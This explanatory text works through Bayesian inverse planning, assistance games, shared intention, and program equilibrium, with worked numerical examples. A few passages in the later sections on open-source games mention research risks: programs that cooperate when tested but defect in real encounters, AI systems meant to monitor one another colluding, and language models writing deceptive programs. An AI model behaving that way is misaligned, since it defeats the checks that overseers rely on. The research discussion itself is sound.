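In the models so far, Ann has known what Bob wants, or at least had an estimate of how much he values each outcome. Usually she can only watch what he does. Bayesian inverse planning is the standard formal account of how she infers his goals from his actions. Planning means finding actions that serve a goal. In inverse planning, Ann considers each goal Bob might have, estimates how likely he would be to take the action she just saw if he had that goal, and shifts her beliefs toward the goals that make the action more likely.

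### Reading a goal from a few steps

Ann needs an assumption about how reliably Bob picks good actions. The usual one is the softmax rule,

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, g)),

where Q(a, g) is how well action a serves goal g and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β is his consistency. At β = 0 he acts at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always taking the best action. Bayes' rule then combines this with P(g), Ann's earlier belief about his goal:

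P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g).

Say Bob comes out of a meeting into the middle of a corridor, with the locked room to the left and the lift to the right. He either wants to get into the room or wants to go home. It is late, so Ann gives the room a probability of only 0.3. A step in the wrong direction costs him two steps, the one he took and the one that undoes it, so the right direction has a Q that is higher by 2. With β = 1, he steps toward his goal with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and away from it with probability 0.12. He steps left, and Ann computes

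P(room | left) = (0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 0.76.

A second step left would take her to 0.96.

People seem to infer goals from more than the actions they observe. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) found that actions influenced people's guesses most, but that timing and whether a goal was achievable also mattered, especially when the actions were uninformative.

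Ann also started with a list of two possible goals, which she wouldn't have in real life. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), people guessed which word somebody was building from lettered blocks. The paper's model uses the blocks stacked so far to generate candidate words, then discards words that would make the moves irrational. It predicted people's guesses better than an exact calculation over hundreds of words. It also reproduced their garden-path errors, where misleading early cues lead people to the wrong word. So Ann may be confident and wrong simply because she never thought of Bob's real goal.

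### Help now, or watch a little longer

Fetching the key reduces Ann's utility by 4. It also adds 10 if Bob wants the room and nothing if he is going home. If p is her probability that he wants the room, going now has an expected utility of 10p − 4, which beats doing nothing when p is above 0.4, the loss divided by the possible gain.

She can also watch one more step and then decide. Help will then be worth only 9, because Bob will spend longer standing outside the door, but she can save herself the trip if he steps right. Waiting is worth

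9 × 0.88p − 4 × (0.88p + 0.12(1 − p)) ≈ 4.9p − 0.5.

Going now is better than waiting for another look when p is above about 0.69. At her starting belief of 0.3, she should wait. One step to the left raises it to 0.76, and she should then go. Between 0.4 and 0.69, helping is better than doing nothing, but waiting for another look is better still.

The threshold rises if a wrong guess also harms Bob. If Ann takes the lift downstairs when he was about to use it, and his delay lowers her payoff by another 6, going now beats doing nothing only if her confidence in her guess is above 0.63. *MindZero* (2026) uses a task with this structure, in which a helper watches somebody who wants to put two coloured blocks together. A helper that infers the goal late has little left to do, and one that commits early to the wrong goal can incur large penalties before it revises its belief.

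### Helpers and hinderers

Nothing in this inference makes Ann kind. She could use the same 0.76 to get to the office first and hide the key. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, put both possibilities into one formula. The reward of a social agent j, who has a goal about another agent i, is

Rⱼ = ρ × E[Rᵢ] − c,

where E[Rᵢ] is the reward j expects i to get and c is the cost of j's action. A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer a negative one. This is close to Levine's weight on another player's money, except that j may first have to work out from i's behaviour what i finds rewarding.

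This account defines helping by the relation between two agents' rewards, not by how the helper moves, so pushing somebody forward, clearing an obstacle and stepping out of the way can all count. An observer who watches both agents can infer at the same time what i wants and whether j is trying to help or hinder i.

Ullman and colleagues tested this with 24 animated scenarios in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. A small agent always wanted to reach one of the two, and about 40% of its moves failed. A large agent could want the flower or the tree, or could want to help or hinder the small one, and it could push both the small agent and, in half the scenarios, a boulder. Twenty adults judged the agents' goals at four points in each scenario. The rival model used no theory of mind. It predicted judgements about the large agent from ten visual cues, such as its distance from the small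 agent and how that distance was changing. The correlations with people's judgements were:

| Large agent's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Cues are enough to tell that somebody is heading for a flower, but they are poor at separating help from hindrance. The cue model often gave the two about equal odds when people were sure which it was. The comparison if anything favours the cue model, because the researchers fitted it to the same judgements it had to predict. When they fitted it to the scenarios without boulders and tested it on those with boulders, its correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.42. They also tuned the inverse-planning model somewhat, by choosing a range of reward settings that suited the data. By the end of the videos, that model agreed with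 people on the most likely goal in 23 of 24 scenarios.

People and the model disagreed about one scene, in which the small agent was nearly at the flower when the large one came up, pushed it once toward the flower and went off to the tree. People judged the push to be help. The model did not classify it as help, because the small agent would have arrived anyway and a rational helper would have saved the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people help others toward goals they think hopeless, which the helper in their model would never do. Even a good correlation between the model's output and people's judgments doesn't show that people carry out these calculations. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which presents a Bayesian model for inferring from ambiguous choices how much somebody values others, explicitly makes no such claim about the brain.

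### Helping somebody who may be helping you

The small agent in the maze doesn't estimate the large one's goal. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) makes both agents social. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that plans a series of actions toward a reward.) Each agent's reward is its own physical reward, plus a weight times its estimate of the other's reward, minus a penalty for acting. A level-0 agent has only a physical goal. A level-1 agent assumes the other is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes the other is at level 1 and may therefore be trying to help or hinder.

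In one example, a yellow robot wants to water a tree, and a red robot helps by carrying the yellow robot's watering can to the tree. At level 1, the yellow robot can't recognise this as help and follows the red robot around. At level 2, it works out where the can is going and meets it there. When the red robot is hindering instead, the level-1 yellow robot keeps trying and failing to get its own can, while the level-2 robot gives up on its own can and takes the red one, which is harder for it to move.

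Twelve people scored videos of 98 such scenarios, each at both levels. Tejwani and colleagues report their model's correlation with people's judgements of social goals as 0.83 in one place and 0.89 in another. The corresponding figures are 0.76 and 0.81 for Ullman and colleagues' model and about 0.2 for a cue-based model. The models rank in the same order either way, but with twelve judges the lead over Ullman and colleagues' model isn't large.

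If the agents know each other's rewards, moving up a level is the same as going through another of Jamison's rounds. For 24 of the 49 pairs of weights that Tejwani and colleagues use, those rounds never settle, because the product of the two weights has an absolute value of 1 or more. How much an agent values the other's reward then depends on the level at which the reasoning stops. If both weights are 2, Ann at level 1 counts Bob's private reward twice as much as her own. At level 2 she counts it only 0.4 times as much, because she is now mostly pleased at how pleased he is for her. At level 3 she again counts it twice as much.

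### Caring about those who care in the same way

The weights in these models stay fixed however the other agent behaves. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, make them depend on what an agent has inferred. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" has the utility

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ × Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff and Bᵢⱼ is its probability that player j has *this same utility function*. It starts at 0.5 and divides the rest among the other types of player, in the simplest case a selfish one and an altruist who values everybody's payoff equally.

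Consider a game in which a player can pay 1 to give the other 3. A reciprocator gives if 3B is above 1, so at a starting belief of 0.5 it gives. Let each type do the opposite of what it intends one time in ten. If Ann opens by keeping her money, Bob's probability that she is a reciprocator falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.17,

and he stops giving. But if Bob kept his money first, perhaps by accident, then a reciprocating Ann would now think *him* selfish, and she would keep hers too. Her keeping is then what both a reciprocator and a selfish player would do, so Bob's probability that she is a reciprocator rises to 0.64. He needs a second-order belief to see the difference between retaliation and selfishness.

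Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs by having Bob assume that Ann believes what an outsider would believe after seeing only what she and Bob both saw. So although Bob knows he slipped, he also knows that it didn't look like a slip to Ann.

Successful types then spread through a population. In randomly generated games with an error rate of 2.5%, reciprocators became the most common type when each pair played at least three rounds. With nine rounds, they beat selfish players at error rates up to about 30%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative strategies without theory of mind, such as tit-for-tat, broke down at error rates above 10%, while reciprocators withstood rates two to three times as high. Reciprocators also cooperated with strangers they would meet only once, provided others could watch.

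In those one-off encounters, cooperation was more vulnerable to errors in perception than in action. It withstood action errors of over 20%, but selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. This is to be expected, since the shortcut assumes that everybody saw the same thing. Cooperation also doesn't require such complex reasoning. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations in which it emerged among agents that merely adjusted their behaviour to each partner.

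### Two helpers and nobody to help

Each of these models gives at least one agent a goal of its own. If Ann and Bob each wanted only what the other wanted, each one's reward would be a multiple of the other's. Both rewards would then have to be zero for every outcome, unless the product of the two multiples was exactly 1. With zero rewards, no action would serve a goal better than any other, so Ann and Bob would learn nothing from watching each other, and both would stand still if moving took effort.

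The outcome is worse if neither realises that the other is a pure helper. Suppose each starts out thinking the other is equally likely to want the room or the lift. Ann steps left to let somebody pass. Bob's probability that she wants the room jumps to 0.88, so he heads left to open it for her. Ann sees this, becomes equally sure that he wants the room, and goes to help. Every further step strengthens the mistake, until both are working on a door that neither cares about. Ann could avoid this by considering that Bob may be heading left for her sake. He would take the same step whether he wanted the room or thought she did, so the step gives her no reason to prefer the first explanation.

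Ullman and colleagues rule the case out by making one agent incapable of social goals. Tejwani and colleagues end the recursion at a level-0 agent with a physical goal, and a Bayesian Reciprocator always gives its own payoff full weight. A base level like this guarantees that Ann reaches an answer, but the answer may be false. If she assumes that Bob has a private goal when he has none, she will still attribute one to him.

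### A helper with no goals of its own

The assistance game is the most asymmetric case, in which one agent has all the goals and the other has none of its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't, where both receive the person's reward. They say a robot that learns that somebody wants coffee shouldn't want coffee itself, but should have the fixed objective of serving that person and get better at it as it learns. Similarly, if Bob wants the window seat, the robot should want him to have it rather than imitate him by wanting it too. Because the robot's objective is fixed, learning changes its beliefs but not its utility function.

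Since the person benefits when the robot understands their goal, acting as they would alone may not be best. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55.

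For years researchers could solve only toy versions of this problem, with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. With a standard learning algorithm, most of the assistant's early guesses about where to put a block were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their method learns to predict the goal separately from choosing actions. Working with a simulated person, the resulting assistant built about a quarter of the house. Real participants needed fewer actions with it than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant broke one or two blocks from walls that were too high, the assistant removed the rest of the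 extra blocks.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games, in which the person's goal may change every round and both the person and the assistant have to learn. Over time, the two achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a vast class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard has fast randomised solutions.

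### Wrong assumptions about the other agent

Inverse planning easily goes wrong if the observer infers a goal without also inferring beliefs. In the original example, Bob tries keys at the door while the right one hangs downstairs. Suppose Ann thinks it equally likely that he wants to get in and that he is sorting his keys. If she assumes he knows where the right key is, she would almost certainly expect him to have gone downstairs if he wanted to get in. She might put the probability of his standing there with his keys at 0.05 if he wants to get in and 0.5 if he is sorting them. Her probability that he wants to get in then drops to 0.09, and she doesn't help him. If she allows for his false belief about the key, the 0.05 becomes perhaps 0.9, and her probability that he wants to get in becomes 0.64.

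People make mistakes even when their beliefs are true. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, observe that a model of near-optimal agents can't explain why people lock themselves out of the house. Their model allows for mistaken goals, plans and actions, and it matched people's inferences better in two kinds of puzzle.

Ann's inference also depends on β. In the corridor, a β of 3 would make her 99% sure after a single step that Bob wanted the room, even if he was only making way for a trolley. A β of 0.2 would leave her 39% sure, just below the level at which she would help. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot did best when it expected people to be moderately rational. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated people trained purely to maximise reward built much faster than real people and predicted real people's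 actions badly. A model that combined imitation of real players with planning produced better assistants.

Sometimes no value of β helps. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain to be placed. The person's next block must go on the side for the low shape, but can go on the side or on top for the tall one. If the robot's prior for the low shape is b and it assumes a perfectly rational person who acts as if alone, a block on the side raises the low shape's probability from b to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.3 that is 0.46, so the robot finishes the tall shape, and a person who wants the low one cannot prevent it.

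Their remedy is a robot that expects people to choose informative actions. It assumes that anyone who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top to leave no doubt, so it takes a block on the side to mean the low shape. This works perfectly if people do choose that way. If those who want the tall shape instead pick either move at random, the robot will be wrong in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of cases, compared with 30% for the literal-minded robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue for this robot on the grounds that it gives people control, since they can always get the right shape by choosing the right move.

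Revealing a goal through action is useful only when the actor wants the observer to know it. If Ann is a hinderer, Bob can take two steps toward the lift before he turns back to the room. This detour adds four steps and lowers the probability she assigns to his wanting the room from 0.3 to below 0.01. Helpers can also be misled when they serve several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches each person's choices and then maximises the sum of their payoffs, which gives each of them a reason to mislead it. The incentive is weaker when the misleading choice is itself worse for the person, as Bob's detour is for him.

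Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. That holds for the selfish players in their simulations, who take the best payoff in each game without looking ahead. But a selfish player who did look ahead could cooperate for the first eight of nine rounds, and the other player could not tell it from a reciprocator until the last.

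## Joint goals and the circle of "I will if you will"

Until now, at least one agent has usually had a goal before the other responded to it. Two people who take on a goal together may have no such starting point. Suppose Ann and Bob could carry a piano down to the hall for a party. It takes two, and each will take on the job only if the other does. If A stands for "Ann takes on the goal" and B for "Bob takes on the goal", their conditions are

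A → B and B → A.

As with the door that each wanted open if and only if the other did, both conditions hold if Ann and Bob both adopt the goal and also if neither does, and nothing determines which happens. Thinking harder doesn't help, because it only leads them into the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

### What it takes to share an intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory of individual intention led to the belief–desire–intention model, also gave an influential account of shared intention. It uses only the attitudes of individuals and the connections between them. Ann and Bob share an intention to move the piano if they meet three conditions:

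- Ann intends that they move the piano, and so does Bob.
- Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

The first condition requires each person to intend that they act together, not just to intend the same kind of action. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig points out that several people may each intend to sing the national anthem because they have all picked it for an audition, whereas the members of a chorus intend to sing it together. But intending to do something together isn't enough. In Bratman's example, two mafiosi each intend that they go to New York together, with the other man in the boot of the car. The second condition excludes this case because neither wants the trip to come about through the other's intention. That condition is also not met if Ann means to use the stairs, Bob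 means to lower the piano from a window, and neither will give way. Without the third condition, Ann might know that Bob is willing but think he doubts that she is, and waste time persuading him.

Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, objected to the first condition by distinguishing intentions from goals. Because other people will decide, an academic can apply for a fellowship and a visiting post in the same year with the goal of getting each, even though she can't have both. She can't intend to get both, because an intention settles a question and she can settle only what is up to her. If Ann intends that she and Bob move the piano, she seems to settle whether he lifts his end. She could do that if he obeyed her orders, but he is supposed to be an equal partner, so whether he lifts it is up to him. Bratman's account therefore seems to need "more discretion than there is to go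 around".

Bratman replied that something can be up to Ann even though it also depends on Bob's decision. If she can predict that he will form the matching intention once he knows of hers, her decision settles whether the piano moves, through a decision he makes freely. Velleman accepted this as a refutation and fell back on a weaker complaint, that intentions about what "we" will do restate the problem of shared discretion without solving it. This complaint has some merit in the piano case, because Ann may correctly predict that Bob will form the intention if she does, and Bob may correctly predict the same about her, while neither has decided anything. Bratman's reply shows that their shared intention would be coherent, but two cautious people still need a way to form it.

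Velleman proposes that they talk, building on Margaret Gilbert's idea that people pool their wills by making conditional commitments. If Ann and Bob each say "I will if you will" and mean "I'll lift if you lift", nobody lifts. Gilbert instead makes each person's action conditional on the other's *commitment*. Ann's statement is then already a conditional commitment. Bob fulfils her condition by answering "Then I will", and she has already fulfilled his. Each must now either help with the piano or have spoken falsely, and wanting to have spoken truly gives them a further motive to help. This also explains why it would be slightly rude of Bob to answer "Well, I will if you will", as though Ann hadn't yet committed herself.

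The proposal raises two problems. Ann commits herself only if Bob does *likewise*, but what counts as "likewise" depends on her commitment, which refers to his. Velleman answers that the two commitments are alike because their content has the same gap. Ann must also recognise that Bob has committed himself, and for this Velleman relies on the conventions of conversation, in which people normally hear and believe each other.

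### When one of them finds out first

Levesque and colleagues ask what holds Ann and Bob to the goal after they have agreed. An individual persistent goal lasts until the agent believes it is achieved, impossible or no longer backed by its reason q. A joint version that only replaces belief with mutual belief, another name for common belief, is too strict. Suppose Ann measures the stairs while Bob is out and finds that the piano will never fit. She has to drop the goal, since she can't pursue what she thinks impossible. Bob doesn't know this, so they don't mutually believe that the goal is impossible, and the definition requires their mutual goal to have continued. Because it didn't, the definition implies that Ann and Bob never had a joint goal.

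The repair is a weaker kind of goal. Agent x has a *weak goal* that p, relative to y, in any of three cases:

- x doesn't believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- x believes that p is true, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants that to be mutually believed.

With MB for mutual belief between x and y, a joint persistent goal is then

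JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MB(x and y both have the goal p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q), MB(x and y both have the weak goal p)).

When Ann finds that the piano won't fit, she now replaces the goal of moving it with the goal of making sure Bob knows it won't fit. Levesque and colleagues prove that this new goal is itself persistent, and that the same holds if she finds that the movers have already taken the piano down. They also prove that a joint persistent goal gives each partner an individual one. So Bob has his own goal of moving the piano, and he can't drop it just because he suspects Ann has dropped hers. If he had only adopted the goal from her, in Castelfranchi's sense, he would stop as soon as he believed she had lost interest.

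Now suppose the piano would fit, but at six o'clock Ann loses interest and goes home without a word. She no longer wants to move it and isn't trying to tell Bob anything, so she doesn't have the weak goal. The definition requires the weak goals to last until there is a suitable mutual belief, and there is none. So Ann and Bob had no joint persistent goal at five o'clock either, when both said "I will". The definition therefore can't describe a broken joint commitment, and it implies that Bob was wrong all along to think there was a commitment. Gilbert's account fits ordinary speech better here, because it makes obligation part of sharing an intention, so Bob can complain that Ann let him down.

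Bob is still moving chairs out of the way. Levesque and colleagues defend his persistence because a committed partner would tell him if the job were hopeless, and because people who gave up at the first doubt would wreck projects that were going well. Both reasons assume that Ann is committed. Since she isn't, he could go on all evening. He can protect himself by agreeing on an expiry time with her and building it into q.

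The treatment of q has a gap, though. If Ann learns privately that the party is off, none of the three cases gives her the goal of telling Bob. She has to keep the goal of moving the piano until they mutually believe that the party is off, so her only reason to tell him is to be released from that goal.

### Messages that may not arrive

For simplicity, Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always establish the right mutual belief, which is reasonable if they are in the same room. But suppose Ann texts Bob "Piano at seven", and texts sometimes go missing. If hers arrives, he knows the plan, but she doesn't know that he does. If he confirms and his reply arrives, she knows that he knows, but he can't be sure of that. Each message that arrives adds one level of belief, but mutual belief requires infinitely many.

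No cleverer exchange of messages can solve this. Suppose the plan has become common belief after some number of messages. If something is common belief, each person also believes that it is. The sender of the last message thinks it may have been lost, so the plan must also be common belief in that case, with one message fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message. So messages can't make the plan common belief unless it already was before anyone sent one. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture.

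People manage to meet by text because they don't need certainty. Suppose each person gets 10 if both come, −20 for coming alone, and 0 for staying home. Ann texts Bob, the text arrives with probability 0.99, and Bob comes if he gets it. Ann expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 from coming, so she comes.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game shows how more confirmations can make things worse. Suppose the phones automatically confirm every text, and every confirmation, until a message goes missing. Bob stays at home if he hears nothing, since there is rarely a piano to move. If Ann sends her text and gets no confirmation, either the text went missing, with probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that Bob heard nothing. Coming is then worth about −5 to her at best, so she stays at home. If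 Bob gets her text but no answer to his confirmation, then by the same reasoning she is probably staying at home, and he stays at home too. The argument repeats for any number of confirmations, so both stay at home even after a hundred have arrived.

### Programs that read each other

Two computer programs that can read each other's code don't have to send messages about what they will do. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either raise their own payoff by 1 or raise the other's by 3. Both get 3 if both are generous and 1 if both are selfish, but each player gets 1 more by being selfish, whatever the other does. In the program version of the game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses. A *program equilibrium*, a term from Moshe Tennenholtz, is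 a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3, and anyone who switches to another program gets at most 1. The program is a literal reading of "I will if you will likewise". Velleman had rejected a similar rule for people because somebody might say "I will" in a private language where "will" means "won't". Identical programs don't have that problem, since they behave identically on the same input. But two programs may behave identically and be written differently, and an extra space in one of them is enough to make both defect.

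*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must be in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

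Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they seem bound to defect because each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them first guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let Prov(p) mean that the system has a proof of p. Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove Prov(p) → p, then it can prove p. Now let A be "Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Ann's". The argument takes four steps:

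1. The system can prove Prov(B) → A and Prov(A) → B, because that is how the programs work.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so Prov(A ∧ B) → Prov(A) ∧ Prov(B).
3. Together these give Prov(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves A ∧ B.

So both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. We can use a method of Gödel's to construct a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then p". Suppose ψ is provable. Then so is "if ψ is provable, then p", and so is the statement that ψ is provable, since the system can check the proof. Together these yield a proof of p. We have assumed that Prov(p) → p, so p is true. This shows that if ψ is provable, then p. That is what ψ states, so we have proved ψ, and p follows. All these steps can take place inside the system.

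"Neither cooperates" was a second solution for the piano but is not one for FairBot, because the bare conditionals linked A to B directly, whereas FairBot links A to the *provability* of B. Barasz and colleagues show that when two programs' actions depend only on what is provable about each other's behaviour, there is exactly one consistent outcome. That outcome depends on how the programmer phrases the condition. If a program cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other defects, two copies of it defect, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. The proof uses the same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

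In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when this trusting program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns one program into the other, and they prove that the two must therefore take opposite actions. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. They checked this and their other results in the proof language Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code, mostly written by AI agents.

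### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot searches for proofs of any length. Critch limited it to proofs of at most k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. A short proof can describe a very long search without going through it. The length of the proof that two limited FairBots cooperate grows only with the logarithm of k, roughly the number of digits in k, while the search covers all proofs up to k characters. The search must therefore find the proof once k passes some threshold, below which both programs may defect. The two programs don't need the same code or the same limit, provided both limits are large enough.

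This makes cooperation possible in principle, but searching through the proofs is too slow to be practical. Duclaux and colleagues work out what their programs do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches. Programs with a limit on proof length also have trouble proving that another program's search fails. Suppose a program cooperates with everybody except one named opponent, and checks for that opponent by searching for a proof. It will cooperate with FairBot, but to verify this, FairBot has to prove that the program's search fails, and that proof may be longer than FairBot's limit. Whether it is depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

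### Taking a small chance on the other

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks the circle without using formal logic. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what the other does. Having ε above 0 keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Some simulated program eventually cooperates outright, the program simulating it copies that, and so on back to the start, so the two programs always cooperate.

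How deep do the simulations go? Let N be the expected number of program runs, counting the first. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε the program starts another that faces the same situation, so

N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs on average, and the chance of needing more than 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A smaller ε makes the program slower but harder to exploit. In the game with payoffs of 1 and 3, a program that always defects gets 1 + 3ε against it, or 1.15 with ε = 0.05, while one that cooperates gets 3. Defecting would do better only if ε were above ⅔.

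With three players, the simulations can multiply without end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one unless ε is at least ½. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to find how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game come before its own, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so every simulation eventually ends. They show that such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that leave every player strictly better off than the others could force them to be. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't always do this.

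*Math for AI safety* (2026) treats copy-checking, proof and simulation as three families of program. They differ in whom they cooperate with, assuming FairBot's search is long enough:

| Opponent | Copy-checker | FairBot | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Same program, written differently | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
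| Always defects | defects | defects | cooperates with probability ε |

A player that knows it faces a program that always cooperates does better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

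*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria (2022)* shows that FairBot, which uses proofs, and the simulating program also cooperate with each other in equilibrium. If FairBot's proof system proves that the simulating program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates. The simulating program is then certain to cooperate too, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates outright. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore does prove that the simulating program is certain to cooperate. Simulation is more practical for something like a large neural network, since one can run a network without being able to prove anything about its output.

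### Seeing only part of the other program

All these programs read each other's full code, in the version that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues examine programs that see less. Suppose Ann and Bob can each always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other's program. Then the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing the programs from outside doesn't solve this if a program can distinguish a test from the real encounter, because it can cooperate in the test and defect in the real encounter.

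They also ran simulations with eight programs, in which the more successful ones spread. When the programs could read each other completely, every sampled population ended in full cooperation. Giving the programs less information generally lowered both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that spread. They treat this partly as a warning, because AI systems meant to check on one another might use knowledge of each other's programs to collude.

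In practice, reading code is hard even when it is available. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in an early tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable, and the next tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate each other. Language models can now write and analyse such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that the models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) replaces code with lists of numbers that can change gradually, as a neural network's parameters do in training. Agents that can't inspect each other at all have to learn from each other's actions.

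### Whether the programs share a goal

FairBot's rule refers only to what the other program *does*, and its code contains no payoffs. If the game were changed so that the action labelled "cooperate" took 3 from the other player, two FairBots would still choose it, and both players would be worse off. An agent that had adopted the other's goal would switch to the other action. FairBot therefore conditions its action on the other program's action without adopting the other's goal. If anyone has a goal here, it is the player who submits FairBot, and that player may care only about their own payoff. By contrast, Ann and Bob's joint persistent goal doesn't tie them to one action, so if the piano won't go down the stairs, they still have a reason to try the window.

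One could apply the condition to goals instead of actions. Suppose Ann and Bob are programs, and each takes on the goal p if it finds a proof that the other takes on p. The same four steps show that both take on p. This solves the piano puzzle for agents that can read each other's code. If finding a proof counts as coming to believe something, each program also adopts the other's goal by Castelfranchi's definition, since it has the goal because it believes the other has it.

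But the argument works for any p. If both programs had the same rule about painting the piano green, both would take on that goal too. Like the two helpers in the corridor, they could end up working towards something nobody had wanted. To prevent this, the rule would need another condition, such as that p serves a goal at least one of them already had.

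## Reasoning about each other to a finite depth

Agents that can't read each other's code have to model each other's reasoning, and they can only do so to a finite depth. The most common method, which Tejwani and colleagues used with their robots, gives each agent a level. A level-0 agent ignores the other agent's reasoning and follows a simple rule, such as acting at random or doing the obvious thing. A level-k agent works out what a level-(k − 1) agent would do and responds to that, so it uses kth-order theory of mind.

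Suppose the missing key is in one of two offices, one near and one far. Ann and Bob set off to look for it at the same moment, without talking. If they search different offices, they find it quickly and each gets 5. If they search the same one, each gets 0. A level-0 searcher goes to the near office.

| Ann's level | Where she expects Bob to go | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (she doesn't think about it) | near |
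| 1 | near | far |
| 2 | far | near |
| 3 | near | far |

Her best response switches at each level, so no level is always best. If she is at level 1 and Bob is at level 2, they search different offices, but if both are at level 1, they meet in the far office.

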